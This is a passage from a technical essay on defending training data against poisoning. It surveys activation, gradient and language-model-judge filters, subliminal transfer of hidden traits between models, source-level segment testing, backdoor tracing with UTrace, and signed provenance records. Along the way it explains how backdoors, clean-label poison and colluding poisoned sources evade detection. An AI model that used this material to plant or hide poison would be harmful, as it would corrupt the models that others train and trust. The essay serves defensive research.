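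Filtering a full dataset was harder. After the researchers removed the fifth of the 10,000 Alpaca examples that DataShield ranked highest, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 33% of requests, down from 62%. The two gradient methods reduced the rate only to 52% and 58%. On Dolly, removing 2,000 examples with DataShield lowered the rate from 81% to 47%, still more than four times the original 11%.

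Zhang and colleagues also report a correlation above 0.9 between their score and GPT-4's ratings of how compliant the answers already in a dataset were. Because this correlation describes existing answers, the fine-tuning tests are better evidence that the score predicts what a model will learn. However, those tests used ordinary data, with no examples written to evade the score. A defender also has to name the trait in advance, and a direction for compliance could easily miss data that make a model favour one politician.

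### Gradients and language-model judges

Gradient-based attribution estimates what an example would do to the model's parameters. A training step of size $\eta$ on example $z$ changes the parameters by $-\eta\nabla\ell(z)$, where $\ell$ is the loss. If $z'$ is an example of the unwanted behaviour, its loss changes by approximately

$$\Delta\ell(z')\approx-\eta\,\nabla\ell(z')\cdot\nabla\ell(z)$$

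When the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive, so training on $z$ lowers the loss on $z'$ and makes the unwanted behaviour more likely. The defender can rank the training examples by this product. This takes more computation and storage than an activation score because the defender must compute a gradient for every example, and each gradient has as many values as the model has trainable parameters. LESS, a 2024 method, reduces both by training only a small set of added parameters and compressing their gradients.

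A defender can use a language model as a judge, giving it each example with instructions on what to look for and getting back a rating. This requires no access to gradients, activations or other model internals, and a person can read the judge's reasons. However, the judge can only rate what is apparent from the text.

Xiao and Aranguri compared all three approaches on data that nobody had deliberately poisoned. The data consisted of 378,341 pairs of better and worse answers used for preference training of OLMo 2 7B, an open language model. Before this training, the model refused almost all harmful requests that ended in a harmless instruction, such as a word limit. Afterwards, it complied with 7.6% of them. In some pairs, an automated grader had marked the answer that complied as the better one.

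The researchers built an activation direction from 150 prompts that triggered the behaviour and compared it with the direction of each training pair. A pair's direction is the difference between the activations of the better and the worse answer. The gradient method used the same 150 prompts, while the judge rated how toxic each answer was. The researchers then deleted the highest-ranked pairs and repeated the preference training. The table shows how often the new models complied.

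| Pairs deleted | Activation direction | Gradients (LESS) | Language-model judge | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 5.1% | 3.8% | 3.5% | 6.8% |
| 12,000 | 3.3% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| 30,000 | 2.9% | 5.8% | 3.6% | 6.7% |
| Cost of ranking all pairs | $30 | $320 | $500 | – |

The judge did best when the researchers deleted few pairs, and the activation direction did best when they deleted many. The best of these results required deleting about 8% of the data. Deleting every answer written by the four source models that were most overrepresented among the top-ranked pairs worked slightly better, with a rate of 2.3%. They could do this because the dataset's creators had recorded which of 20 models wrote each answer.

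The $30 covers only the ranking. To find the 150 prompts, the researchers took 8,000 prompts, with and without the added instruction, and generated 100 answers to each version from the model before preference training and another 100 from the model after it. Another language model then had to rate about 3.2 million answers. The gradient method also needs this step, but the judge doesn't. Both methods also depended on somebody having trained the model and noticed the behaviour, so the comparison is about investigating a known problem. At the same rates, ranking 1,000,000 pairs would cost about $80 with activations, $850 with gradients and $1,300 with a judge. None of these is expensive for a company that trains language models, so the choice shouldn't depend on cost alone.

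Language-model judges find deliberate poisoning harder to detect than mislabelled answers. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, found that perplexity filters, bias detectors and language-model judges did not adequately defend against subtly biased training data. Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026), in *Thought-Transfer*, report that perplexity filtering was ineffective against poisoned reasoning data and that judges detected it only at high false positive rates.

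### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered that one language model can pass a trait to another through data whose meaning is unrelated to the trait, which they called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes the standard experiment, in which a "teacher" model is told to love cats and then continues sequences of numbers. Fine-tuning a "student" model on those numbers can make it more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. Misaligned behaviour can pass between models in the same way.

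Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, a small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher. A simplified version of the argument starts with a student with parameters $\theta_0$ and a teacher with parameters $\theta_0+\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a small change that includes the trait. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the model's output for some input changes with its parameters. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes a step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference between the outputs, its parameters change by

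$$\delta=\eta\,J^\top J\Delta \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta=\eta\,\|J\Delta\|_2^2\ \ge\ 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, and it moves closer whenever their outputs differ. This holds for any input, such as a request for numbers or code. Both models must start from the same parameters, because otherwise the student's $J$ doesn't describe how the teacher's outputs changed.

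This is why a filter that checks meaning can't find the poison. It can remove every mention of cats, but the trait influenced which numbers were chosen, and those numbers mean nothing in themselves. Hu, Koyejo and Potts note that, in the original work, language models that inspected the data couldn't infer the animal.

Researchers disagree about which statistical traces carry the trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that most of the effect comes from "divergence tokens", which occur at the rare positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the answers destroyed the signal. By contrast, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that replacing the teacher's numbers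 with random ones drawn at the same overall frequencies preserved 40 to 92% of the effect in small Pythia models, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo models.

It is also unclear how closely related the teacher and student must be. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether preferences for three animals transferred between a Qwen model and an OLMo model, in both directions, and found no transfer. The largest increase was from 11.9% to 13.2%. Tang and colleagues found weak transfer between different models when they tried many training settings. The table shows how often a student favoured the animal more than every comparable student trained on unbiased numbers, and by how much.

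| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

All of these counts were well above chance, so the effect does not strictly require shared starting parameters, but they make it much stronger. The Pythia models in the first four rows have only 160 million parameters, which may limit how far the result applies to larger models. Contributors to a decentralised network could easily meet the condition of shared starting parameters without intending to, if they generate data with the public model that the network later fine-tunes.

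A student model doesn't always acquire the teacher's trait, even when the two models are related. Hu, Koyejo and Potts saw very little change in two Llama models under the usual training procedure, although the trait was recoverable from their training data. When the researchers changed the procedure, the same data transferred the trait. A failed transfer in one trial run is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is clean.

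Draganov, Dur and colleagues (February 2026) reported in *Phantom Transfer* that poisoning survived every data-level defence they tested, even when the defenders knew exactly how the attack worked.

### Testing a dataset as a whole

A defender can check whether each example looks harmful enough to remove (single-example detection) or estimate what training on the whole dataset would do to a model (dataset-level detection). A dataset can contain strong evidence of poisoning even if no single example does. Suppose one number appears first in 10% of ordinary answers and 11% of answers from a biased teacher. One answer would give the defender almost no evidence, but in 10,000 answers from the biased teacher, the number would appear first about 1,100 times instead of 1,000, a difference of more than three standard deviations. If only 100 of the 10,000 answers came from the biased teacher, the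 expected excess would be one answer, far too small to detect. The defender also needs to know what ordinary answers look like.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, predict a dataset's effect from its average activations. They run every example through the model before fine-tuning, average the activations at the last token, and add a multiple of this average to the model's activations while it answers test questions. If the model then names one politician unusually often, fine-tuning on the data may have the same effect. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite. A keyword filter and GPT-4o found nothing suspicious in any of the four datasets.

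| Hidden preference | Before fine-tuning | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method predicted the right direction in three cases but greatly underestimated the effect for Reagan and was wrong about New York. It took about 450 seconds of GPU time for the panda dataset, compared with 2,519 for fine-tuning. The researchers tried several multiples of the average and reported the best result, but a defender would have to choose one without knowing the answer. Every example in these datasets came from a biased source, whereas a defender of pooled data would face a mixture of biased and ordinary data, which Wang and colleagues left for later work.

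The method also requires a list of questions about possible preferences. SALVE, the method that Hu, Koyejo and Potts propose, instead tries to describe a hidden trait in words. If a teacher answered under an unknown instruction $s^*$, the average loss of the original model under a candidate instruction $s$ is

$$L(s)=\text{constant}+\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,s)\big)\Big]$$

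$p(\cdot\mid x,s)$ gives the probabilities of possible answers to prompt $x$, and the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero only if the two sets of probabilities match, so the teacher's own instruction fits the data best. SALVE first finds a list of vectors that, used in place of an instruction, fits the data well. It then prompts the model to put the vectors into words, building the text one sentence at a time and keeping the versions with the lowest loss.

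The researchers tested SALVE on number sequences from teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls. It produced an instruction naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, compared with seven for its closest predecessor and none for any of seven other methods. When the researchers diluted the data with unbiased numbers, SALVE still identified the animal as long as the data changed the student model's behaviour. It was much less reliable when the teacher's preference came from altered activations instead of an instruction.

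SALVE also worked on 25,000 pairs that the researchers had selected from real preference data because they would encourage sycophancy or misalignment. For almost all models, at least one of three runs produced an instruction that pointed to the trait. On randomly selected pairs, the instructions were almost always generic, which suggests few false alarms. Some successful instructions contained invented details, so a person would still need to test them.

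Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, use several datasets from the same teacher. They fine-tune the same model separately on each dataset $j$ and record the change in its parameters, $\Delta_j$. The hidden trait should contribute about equally to every change, while useful skills vary with the task. With $\bar\Delta$ the average change and $S$ the matrix that describes how the changes vary around it, the estimated direction of the trait is

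$$\hat u=\frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\|S^{-1}\bar\Delta\|_2}$$

Suppose three datasets change the model by 1, 1.1 and 0.9 along the trait's direction, and by 10, 4 and 4 along the direction of a skill. The average change is six times larger for the skill. Dividing each average by its variance gives about 150 for the trait and 0.75 for the skill, so the trait dominates the result. The defender can amplify the resulting direction, read what the model writes, and remove the direction if it is harmful. In tests on animal preferences, the method recovered the traits and suppressed them with almost no loss of performance.

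The method always returns some direction, even when there is no hidden trait, so the defender has to interpret the result. It also requires several varied datasets that the defender knows came from the same teacher. If contributions are anonymous, the defender may not know which datasets to group together.

### Auditing the trained model

An audit of the fine-tuned model can catch harm that no test of the data predicted. Xiao and Aranguri found OLMo 2's compliance problem without looking for it. They compared the model's answers to real users' prompts before and after preference training, then clustered the changes together with the training pairs that pointed in similar directions. One cluster contained newly bold headings, another contained longer replies to greetings, and a third contained harmful requests that the model had started to obey. A person still had to read the clusters and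 decide which mattered.

Activations can help here too. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) finds that fine-tuning on a narrow subject shifts a model's activations recognisably, which the researchers think is a form of overfitting. Xiao and Aranguri caution that this makes behaviours easier to detect in specially prepared test models than in models trained on varied data. In Draganov and colleagues' experiments, audits sometimes detected that an attack had occurred, but did worse when the behaviour depended on a trigger.

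An audit also needs a control, which is a copy of the same model fine-tuned on comparable data without the suspected bias. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that preferences for particular animals rose and fell during fine-tuning even when the data contained no intended preference. The initially strongest preferences fluctuated most. Without a control, an auditor could mistake this drift for poisoning and blame honest contributors. Even a reliable audit wouldn't identify the contributor responsible. To do that, the defender needs to know where each example came from.

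## Testing data source by source with provenance records

A defender can test whether some of the training data did harm by retraining the model without that data and comparing the two models. Provenance records help the defender decide which examples to leave out together. The first version of this method tested single examples and did not use provenance.

### Reject on Negative Impact

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack on SpamBayes, an open-source filter that scores each word by how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate messages. The attacker sends emails that contain a whole dictionary. The recipient correctly labels them as spam, and the filter raises the spam score of every word in them. When emails with 90,000 common words made up 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate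 messages.

Their defence, Reject on Negative Impact, measures what one message does to the filter. To test message $Q$, the defender draws a training sample $T_t$ of 20 messages and a validation sample $V_t$ of 50 from the existing pool. The defender trains one filter on $T_t$ and another on $T_t$ plus $Q$, then counts the legitimate validation messages that each classifies correctly. If $c(A,V)$ is that count for a filter trained on $A$, the impact of $Q$ is the average change over five draws:

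$$\text{impact}(Q)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{t=1}^{5}\big[c(T_t\cup\{Q\},V_t)-c(T_t,V_t)\big]$$

The defender rejects $Q$ if the impact is strongly negative. Training on a dictionary email made the filter misclassify at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, more than a quarter of those in the validation sample. None of the 120 ordinary spam messages caused more than 4.4 additional errors of this kind. A threshold between the two figures caught every dictionary email without a false alarm.

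Most poison has a much weaker effect than a dictionary email, whose influence the test magnifies by making it one of only 21 training messages. The gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues studied did not take hold even with 100 poisoned documents. If 250 such documents were tested one at a time, all would probably pass, because adding one to a clean sample would not create the backdoor and removing one would leave the other 249.

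The test also failed against a focused attack, in which the attacker fills spam with words likely to appear in a particular future email, such as a competitor's bid. The filter blocks the bid when it arrives. No message in the validation sample resembles the bid, so the defender doesn't detect the damage.

Computing time is another problem. Testing 1,000,000 examples with five draws each takes at least 5 million training runs. SpamBayes trains by counting words in 20 messages, but a neural network takes far longer to train. Random choices during training also change a network, which can hide the effect of one example. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effect of removing each of 50 examples from the training data of the small version of GPT-2. It repeated the whole comparison with 50 random seeds, which took 2,550 training runs.

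### From single examples to segments

Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017) applied the same comparison to whole segments in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*. They assumed that the attacker controls only some of the sources and cannot forge the provenance records. If a few hacked sensors supply all the poison, grouping the data by sensor puts it in a few segments.

The defender has to choose a suitable provenance feature, such as the device, its firmware version, its location or the user account. In the researchers' example of credit card fraud, the account is a good choice because a criminal can misreport a transaction but cannot change which account the card company posts it to.

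With a trusted set $T$, which the defender might verify by hand or collect from closely controlled sources, the procedure has four steps:

1. Link each untrusted example to its provenance record, and group the untrusted data $D$ into segments $S_1,\dots,S_k$.
2. For segment $S_i$, train one model on $D$ and another on $D$ without $S_i$.
3. Measure the accuracy of both models on $T$. Flag the segment if the model trained without it does better:

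$$\text{acc}(D\setminus S_i;\,T)>\text{acc}(D;\,T)$$

4. Delete a flagged segment from $D$ before testing the next one.

If 1,000,000 examples come from 1,000 accounts, the defender retrains the model about 1,000 times instead of at least 1,000,000. A segment of 1,000 examples also affects the model more than one example does, so its effect is easier to distinguish from chance. The order of the tests can affect the result because of the last step.

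### Testing without a trusted set

Verified data can be expensive or impossible to get, so Baracaldo and colleagues also describe a version for data that is entirely untrusted. The defender randomly assigns half of each segment to a training set and half to an evaluation set. When testing a segment, the defender removes its examples from the evaluation set as well, and flags it if

$$\text{acc}(D_{\text{train}}\setminus S_i;\;D_{\text{eval}}\setminus S_i)>\text{acc}(D_{\text{train}};\;D_{\text{eval}}\setminus S_i)$$

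A flagged segment then leaves both sets for good. (The paper's formal listing has an error at this point. Taken literally, it would delete everybody else's evaluation data and keep the suspect's. The description in words is correct.)

The researchers show why the suspect's data must leave the evaluation set with a small simulation of logistic regression, a simple method that here finds a boundary between two classes on a line. They generated 200 honest points, each with a position $x$ and a label $y$ of 0 or 1. The probability of label 1 rises with $x$:

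$$P(y=1\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The true boundary is therefore at $x=0$. A compromised source adds 10 points at $x=10$ and 20 at $x=1$, all with the label 0. The points total 230, although the paper gives 240. Half go into the training set and half into the evaluation set.

| | Trained with the suspect's data | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary between the classes | 2.84 | −0.20 |
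| Accuracy if the suspect's points stay in the evaluation set | 82% | 78% |
| Accuracy if they leave it | 82% | 93% |

The poison pulls the boundary far to the right of its true position. The suspect's points at $x=1$ now lie on the side of label 0, so the poisoned model's predictions match their false labels. Removing the suspect's data from training moves the boundary back almost to zero, and the same points then count as errors. If they stay in the evaluation set, the retrained model scores worse than the poisoned one even though it is the better model, and the defender fails to detect the source. Without provenance records, the defender wouldn't know which evaluation points to remove.

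Two poisoned sources can still keep each other from being detected. In a follow-up paper, *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues gave device A 40 points at $x=5$ and device B 40 points at $x=2.5$, again all labelled 0. Together, these points moved the boundary to 4.54. When the defender tests A, B's points remain in the evaluation set. Removing A's data moves the boundary back past B's points, and accuracy falls from 89% to 78%, so A appears honest. B can use a similar trick to make an honest device look poisoned.

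In this simulation, the test could still catch B. The researchers therefore suggest that whenever the defender finds a poisoned device, it should retest all the others, whatever their earlier results. In the worst case, the number of tests grows with the square of the number of segments, so 1,000 accounts would need about a million tests instead of 1,000. An attacker with many accounts could arrange such collusion alone.

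### Experiments with support vector machines

The experiments used support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes with the widest possible margin. Compromised devices supplied only poisoned data and honest devices only clean data, which makes the segments easier to tell apart than if attackers had mixed the two. The researchers compared segment testing with Calibrated RONI, a later version of Reject on Negative Impact, and measured accuracy on separate clean data.

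The first dataset was synthetic, with two features and two classes. The attacker took honest points, flipped their labels and moved them towards the other class. Ten honest devices and two compromised ones contributed data, and 200 of the points were poisoned. Without a defence, the attack lowered accuracy by about 20%. Segment testing needed at least 120 trusted points to do better than no defence, and came close to perfect detection with 280. Calibrated RONI did poorly even with larger trusted sets.

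The researchers then varied the share of compromised devices and the number of points from each device. The table shows average accuracy without a defence, followed by accuracy after segment testing. Random guessing gives 50%.

| Devices compromised | 10 points per device | 50 points per device | 70 points per device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68.4% / 80.2% | 85.8% / 83.4% | 87.8% / 88.0% |
| 20% | 50.1% / 75.4% | 62.1% / 72.8% | 67.6% / 79.2% |
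| 30% | 50.0% / 66.5% | 50.2% / 73.0% | 51.0% / 72.8% |
| 50% | 50.0% / 67.0% | 50.0% / 83.3% | 50.0% / 72.0% |
| 70% | 50.0% / 50.0% | 50.0% / 56.3% | 50.0% / 59.8% |

With 50 points per device and 10% of devices compromised, the defence lowered accuracy. With 70 points, it made almost no difference. Calibrated RONI did better in both cases, with accuracies of 89.0% and 90.1%. The defence probably did poorly because it deletes a segment if removing it raises accuracy at all. Removing honest data can raise accuracy slightly by chance, and when there is little poison to find, the harm from these mistaken deletions can outweigh the benefit of removing poison.

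According to the paper's text, neither defence improves accuracy once half or more of the devices are compromised, but the table shows large gains at 50%. That statement refers to a separate test with 100 points per device. The 83.3% in the table is also higher than the result for the same device size at every lower share of compromised devices except 10%, where it was about equal. The averages are therefore probably quite noisy.

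Segment testing can miss poisoned data when many devices are compromised. If their data has already reduced the model to guessing, removing one device's data may leave it guessing, so the defender sees no improvement and keeps that device. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest a variant that would avoid this problem. The defender would train a model on part of the trusted set, add one untrusted source at a time and reject any source that makes the model worse.

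The second attack used handwritten fours and zeros from MNIST, with poisoned images computed to do the classifier as much damage as possible. Segment testing improved accuracy greatly with 90 trusted images and was nearly perfect with 150. But the training set had only 120 images, 20 of them poisoned, so a defender with 150 trusted images could simply train on those instead. The researchers did not compare segment testing with a model trained that way. The case for segment testing is stronger when the untrusted data is much larger than the trusted set or covers things that the trusted set lacks.

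### A threshold for chance differences

In the follow-up, Baracaldo and colleagues replaced the simple rule with a calibrated threshold. The defender trains the model without a segment-sized sample of trusted data and measures the change in accuracy. After repeating this 20 times, the defender flags an untrusted segment only if removing it improves accuracy by more than the average change plus one standard deviation. With 300 trusted points and 100 points per device, this version improved accuracy even when 70% of the devices were compromised.

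The threshold still allows many false alarms. If the changes follow a bell curve, about 16% of honest segments exceed it. In a network of 1,000 accounts with 10 attackers, the defender would flag about 157 of the 990 honest accounts. Even if the defender also caught all 10 attackers, only about 6% of the flagged accounts would be malicious. A stricter threshold would flag fewer honest contributors but miss more poison.

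When there are many segments, a single one may hardly affect the model. The researchers recommend drawing 10 to 20 segments at random, training on them with and without the suspect segment, and averaging the results over several draws. If there are 1,000 accounts, each supplies 0.1% of the data on average, but a suspect account would supply 5 to 9% of the sample that includes it. The defender can run these small tests in parallel.

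The follow-up also uses the MNIST digits to test the version without a trusted set. This version improved accuracy when less than 25% of the data was poisoned, but at 25% it did no better than having no defence.

### The cost of retraining

In 2018, three of the four researchers behind the original segment-testing method criticised it in the paper that introduced activation clustering. Chen and colleagues argue that both Reject on Negative Impact and segment testing require too much retraining for deep neural networks, with the number of training runs on the order of the size of the dataset. This estimate is accurate for tests of single examples, but segment testing needs only about one run per segment. That is manageable with a dozen hospitals and a small model, but infeasible with thousands of accounts and a large language model.

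Running the tests on a much smaller proxy model can save money. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of different sizes on ten different selections of data, such as text from a single source. They then measured how closely the losses of small and large models rose and fell together across the selections. The losses of a 57-million-parameter model generally tracked those of a 760-million-parameter model closely, although the smaller model took 175 times less computing to train. This held even on some tasks where the small model's answers were no better than guesses. A 40-million-parameter model, which took 370 times less computing, tracked the large model poorly on two of the six test sets.

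These experiments compared ordinary data sources. A proxy can miss rare poison, as can any trial run on a sample of the data. The 57-million-parameter model trained on about one-thirteenth as much text as the large one, so a random sample of that size would include only about 19 of 250 poisoned documents. A proxy is better suited to finding a source whose data is bad throughout.

Influence estimates avoid retraining altogether. They use gradients from the finished model to predict what would happen if a group of examples had been absent. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, start from the quantity that segment testing measures directly. Let $f$ be a measure of error to be predicted, such as the loss on a trusted set, $\hat\theta$ the parameters after training on all $N$ examples, and $\hat\theta_{-S}$ the parameters after training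 without segment $S$. The true effect of removing the segment is

$$I(S)=f(\hat\theta_{-S})-f(\hat\theta)$$

The usual estimate adds up a separate effect for each example. Heo and colleagues add a term for each pair:

$$\hat I(S)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in S}\nabla f(\hat\theta)\cdot u_i+\frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{i,j\in S}u_i^\top H_f\,u_j$$

Here $u_i/N$ is the estimated change in the parameters when example $i$ is absent, and the matrix $H_f$ describes how the slope of $f$ changes as the parameters move. The second sum matters when examples resemble one another. Suppose a segment contains ten nearly identical harmful examples, and removing any one of them would lower the loss by about 0.02. The usual estimate adds these reductions to get 0.20. If the pair terms add up to 0.05, the corrected estimate is 0.15. The number of pairs grows with the square of the segment's size, so the correction can be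 especially important for a contributor who submits many similar examples.

Across six combinations of datasets and fairly small models, the corrected estimate matched the ranking of groups from actual retraining substantially better than the usual estimate did. *MAGIC* (2025) reports nearly perfect predictions of how removing some of the training data would have changed one particular trained model, including for language models. These predictions leave out the differences that a new random start would introduce.

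A defender can also use unlearning, which trains the finished model further to remove a group's influence. *GUDA* (2026) uses unlearning to estimate how a generated image would change if the training data had lacked a whole artistic style. Retraining without the group remains the standard for judging such estimates. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) warns against treating influence estimates as definitive evidence about individual examples. A network might therefore use these estimates to decide which accounts to test by retraining before it withholds anyone's pay.

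Xiao and Aranguri similarly reduced the amount of testing needed with OLMo 2. Their activation scores pointed to four of the 20 source models, so they could delete those four models' answers and retrain once instead of testing each source model separately.

### Backdoors that leave accuracy unchanged

Chen and colleagues' other objection is more serious, because faster computers don't solve it. Segment testing detects poisoned data by the accuracy it costs the model, but a backdoored model works normally until an input contains the trigger. The defender's trusted set contains no such inputs, so removing the poisoned segment doesn't visibly improve accuracy. The focused attack on SpamBayes also relied on the trusted set lacking the inputs it targeted.

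The film-review backdoor that Wallace and colleagues planted lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by only 0.1 percentage points. If one account had supplied all 50 poisoned examples, removing its data would have corrected about one more answer in a trusted set of 1,000 sentences. If the account had also supplied useful honest reviews, removing its data might have lowered accuracy. Proxies and influence estimates could miss the backdoor for the same reason if they predict only accuracy on ordinary inputs.

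However, the suspect segment itself may already contain triggered inputs. Chen and colleagues' exclusionary reclassification, described earlier for clusters, could work for segments too. A model trained without the segment should give the poisoned examples different labels from the attacker's wrong ones. This would work best when much of the segment is poisoned, because a few wrong labels among thousands of clean examples would look like ordinary mistakes. The test would miss clean-label poison, as it does with clusters. It would also fail if another account had supplied enough poison to preserve the backdoor.

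For language models, the defender can look for planted behaviour instead of lost accuracy. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) study poison that makes a model insert a chosen name or sentence whenever it performs a certain task, such as writing a short verse. The task itself sets off the behaviour, so there is no separate trigger to find. They compare the fine-tuned model with the base model on prompts from 141 tasks and select the three tasks on which the predicted next words differ most. They then sample answers from both models and classify the fine-tuned model as poisoned if a word or phrase occurs in at least 60% of its answers to a task and in none of the base model's.

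Sun and colleagues tested the method on 216 poisoned models and report few false alarms on clean ones. In the main set, each model had trained on 1,000 honest examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. Stronger attacks were easier to detect. The method doesn't identify the source of the poison, but a defender could repeat the fine-tuning, leaving out one segment at a time, and see which removal makes the planted phrase disappear. The method works only if its list of tasks includes the one the attacker chose. It would probably miss a backdoor triggered by a rare string, because none of the prompts would contain that string.

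### Tracing a backdoor to its source

Once somebody notices a triggered input, the defender can use it in place of the trusted set. Camel, an earlier method, uses unlearning to remove each contributor's influence in turn and checks whether the model's mistake on that input disappears. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) found in *UTrace* that this can fail when several contributors each supply part of the poison. If two accounts each supplied 250 poisoned documents, removing either account would leave 250, which was enough for the backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment, so both accounts would look innocent. Fully retraining the model without one account has the same weakness.

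UTrace instead uses gradient-based attribution, the approach described earlier for fine-tuning data. At several points saved during training, it measures the cosine similarity between the gradient of each training example and that of the misclassified input. If $g_{i1}\ge g_{i2}\ge\dots$ are the combined similarities for contributor $i$'s examples in descending order, the contributor's score is the average of the $k$ highest:

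$$s_i=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}g_{ij}$$

Suppose five of a contributor's 5,000 examples are poisoned and have a similarity of 0.9, while the rest have a similarity of 0. The average over all examples is 0.0009, but the average over the 32 highest-scoring examples is 0.14. For a given model, an example's similarity also doesn't depend on whether somebody else submitted a copy, so spreading the poison across accounts protects an attacker less.

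Rose and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with ten contributors, one to four of whom were malicious. The table shows the share of malicious contributors that each method identified from a single misclassified image. BadNets adds a visible trigger to mislabelled images, and the subpopulation attack mislabels images from one part of the data. The other two attacks use clean-label poison.

| Attack | Unlearning, 1 malicious | Unlearning, 4 malicious | UTrace, 1 malicious | UTrace, 4 malicious |
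|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Subpopulation | 92% | 1.6% | 72% | 24% |
| Witches' Brew | 25% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent | 79% | 9% | 35% | 0.2% |

UTrace wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of honest contributors in these tests, compared with up to 2.5% for unlearning. It identified 81% of malicious contributors, while unlearning identified 5%, on film reviews with a writing style as the trigger. Neither method was reliable against clean-label poison, especially when four contributors shared it. Rose and colleagues suggest that better results may require several misclassified inputs or more information about the attack.

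## Signed and hashed records of where data came from

Segment testing and source tracing are only as reliable as the provenance records they use. Baracaldo and colleagues assumed that an attacker could not forge those records. Cryptography largely justifies that assumption, but a poisoned example can still have an authentic record.

### Hashes, signatures, logs and attestation

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always has the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If a curator publishes a dataset's hash, a user can hash the downloaded copy and compare the two. A match shows that the copy is identical to the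 file the curator hashed, unless someone has also replaced the published hash.

A digital signature protects against such a replacement. The signer has a private key $k$, which stays secret, and a public key $K$, which anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature $\sigma$ from the hash $H(x)$ of the data $x$, and the user verifies it with the public key:

$$\sigma=\text{Sign}(k,H(x)) \qquad\qquad \text{accept } x \text{ if } \text{Verify}(K,H(x),\sigma)=\text{true}$$

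Nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the private key. The user still has to know who owns the public key. A certificate authority, an organisation that verifies identities, can sign a statement linking that key to a name.

An append-only log is a list that people can add to but cannot secretly change. The hash of each entry $e_t$ also covers the hash before it:

$$h_t=H(e_t,\,h_{t-1})$$

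Altering the third entry changes $h_3$ and every later hash, so anyone who saved a later hash can detect the change. A blockchain is a log of this kind. A log also fixes the order of its entries, whereas signers can put any date on a signature by changing their own clocks.

Hardware attestation lets someone verify remotely which program a computer ran. Some processors have a protected area, called a secure enclave or trusted execution environment, that the rest of the computer cannot read or alter. The processor hashes the program in that area and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. A hospital could use this to show its partners that it had run the agreed training program, without sharing any patient data.

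### One dataset from collection to training

Suppose a network collects film reviews from 1,000 accounts. A curator then removes duplicates and corrects formatting errors, and a company trains a classifier on the result.

| Step | Record | What a valid record establishes |
|---|---|---|
| An account submits a review | Hash of the text and label, signed with the account's key | Somebody with that key submitted this text with this label |
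| The network stores the review | Log entry with the hash and signature | The review arrived after earlier entries and before later ones, and nobody has altered it since |
| The curator cleans the data | New hashes, signed by the curator and linked to the old ones | The curator approved these versions, and names the originals they came from |
| The company downloads the dataset | Hashes of the downloaded files, compared with the curator's | The company has exactly what the curator published |
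| The company trains the classifier | Attestation that covers the training program and the hashes of its input | This program ran on these data |
| A user downloads the classifier | Hash of the model, signed by the company | The user has the model that the company released |

The hash has to cover the label as well as the text. If an account signed only the text, somebody with access to the network's storage could flip the label from "negative" to "positive", and the signature would still be valid.

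Cleaning the data also causes a problem, because correcting a single comma changes a review's hash, which then no longer matches the account's signature. The curator therefore has to keep the original, or at least its hash and signature, with the corrected version. Anyone verifying the correction itself must compare the two texts or rerun the cleaning program.

### Microsoft's design

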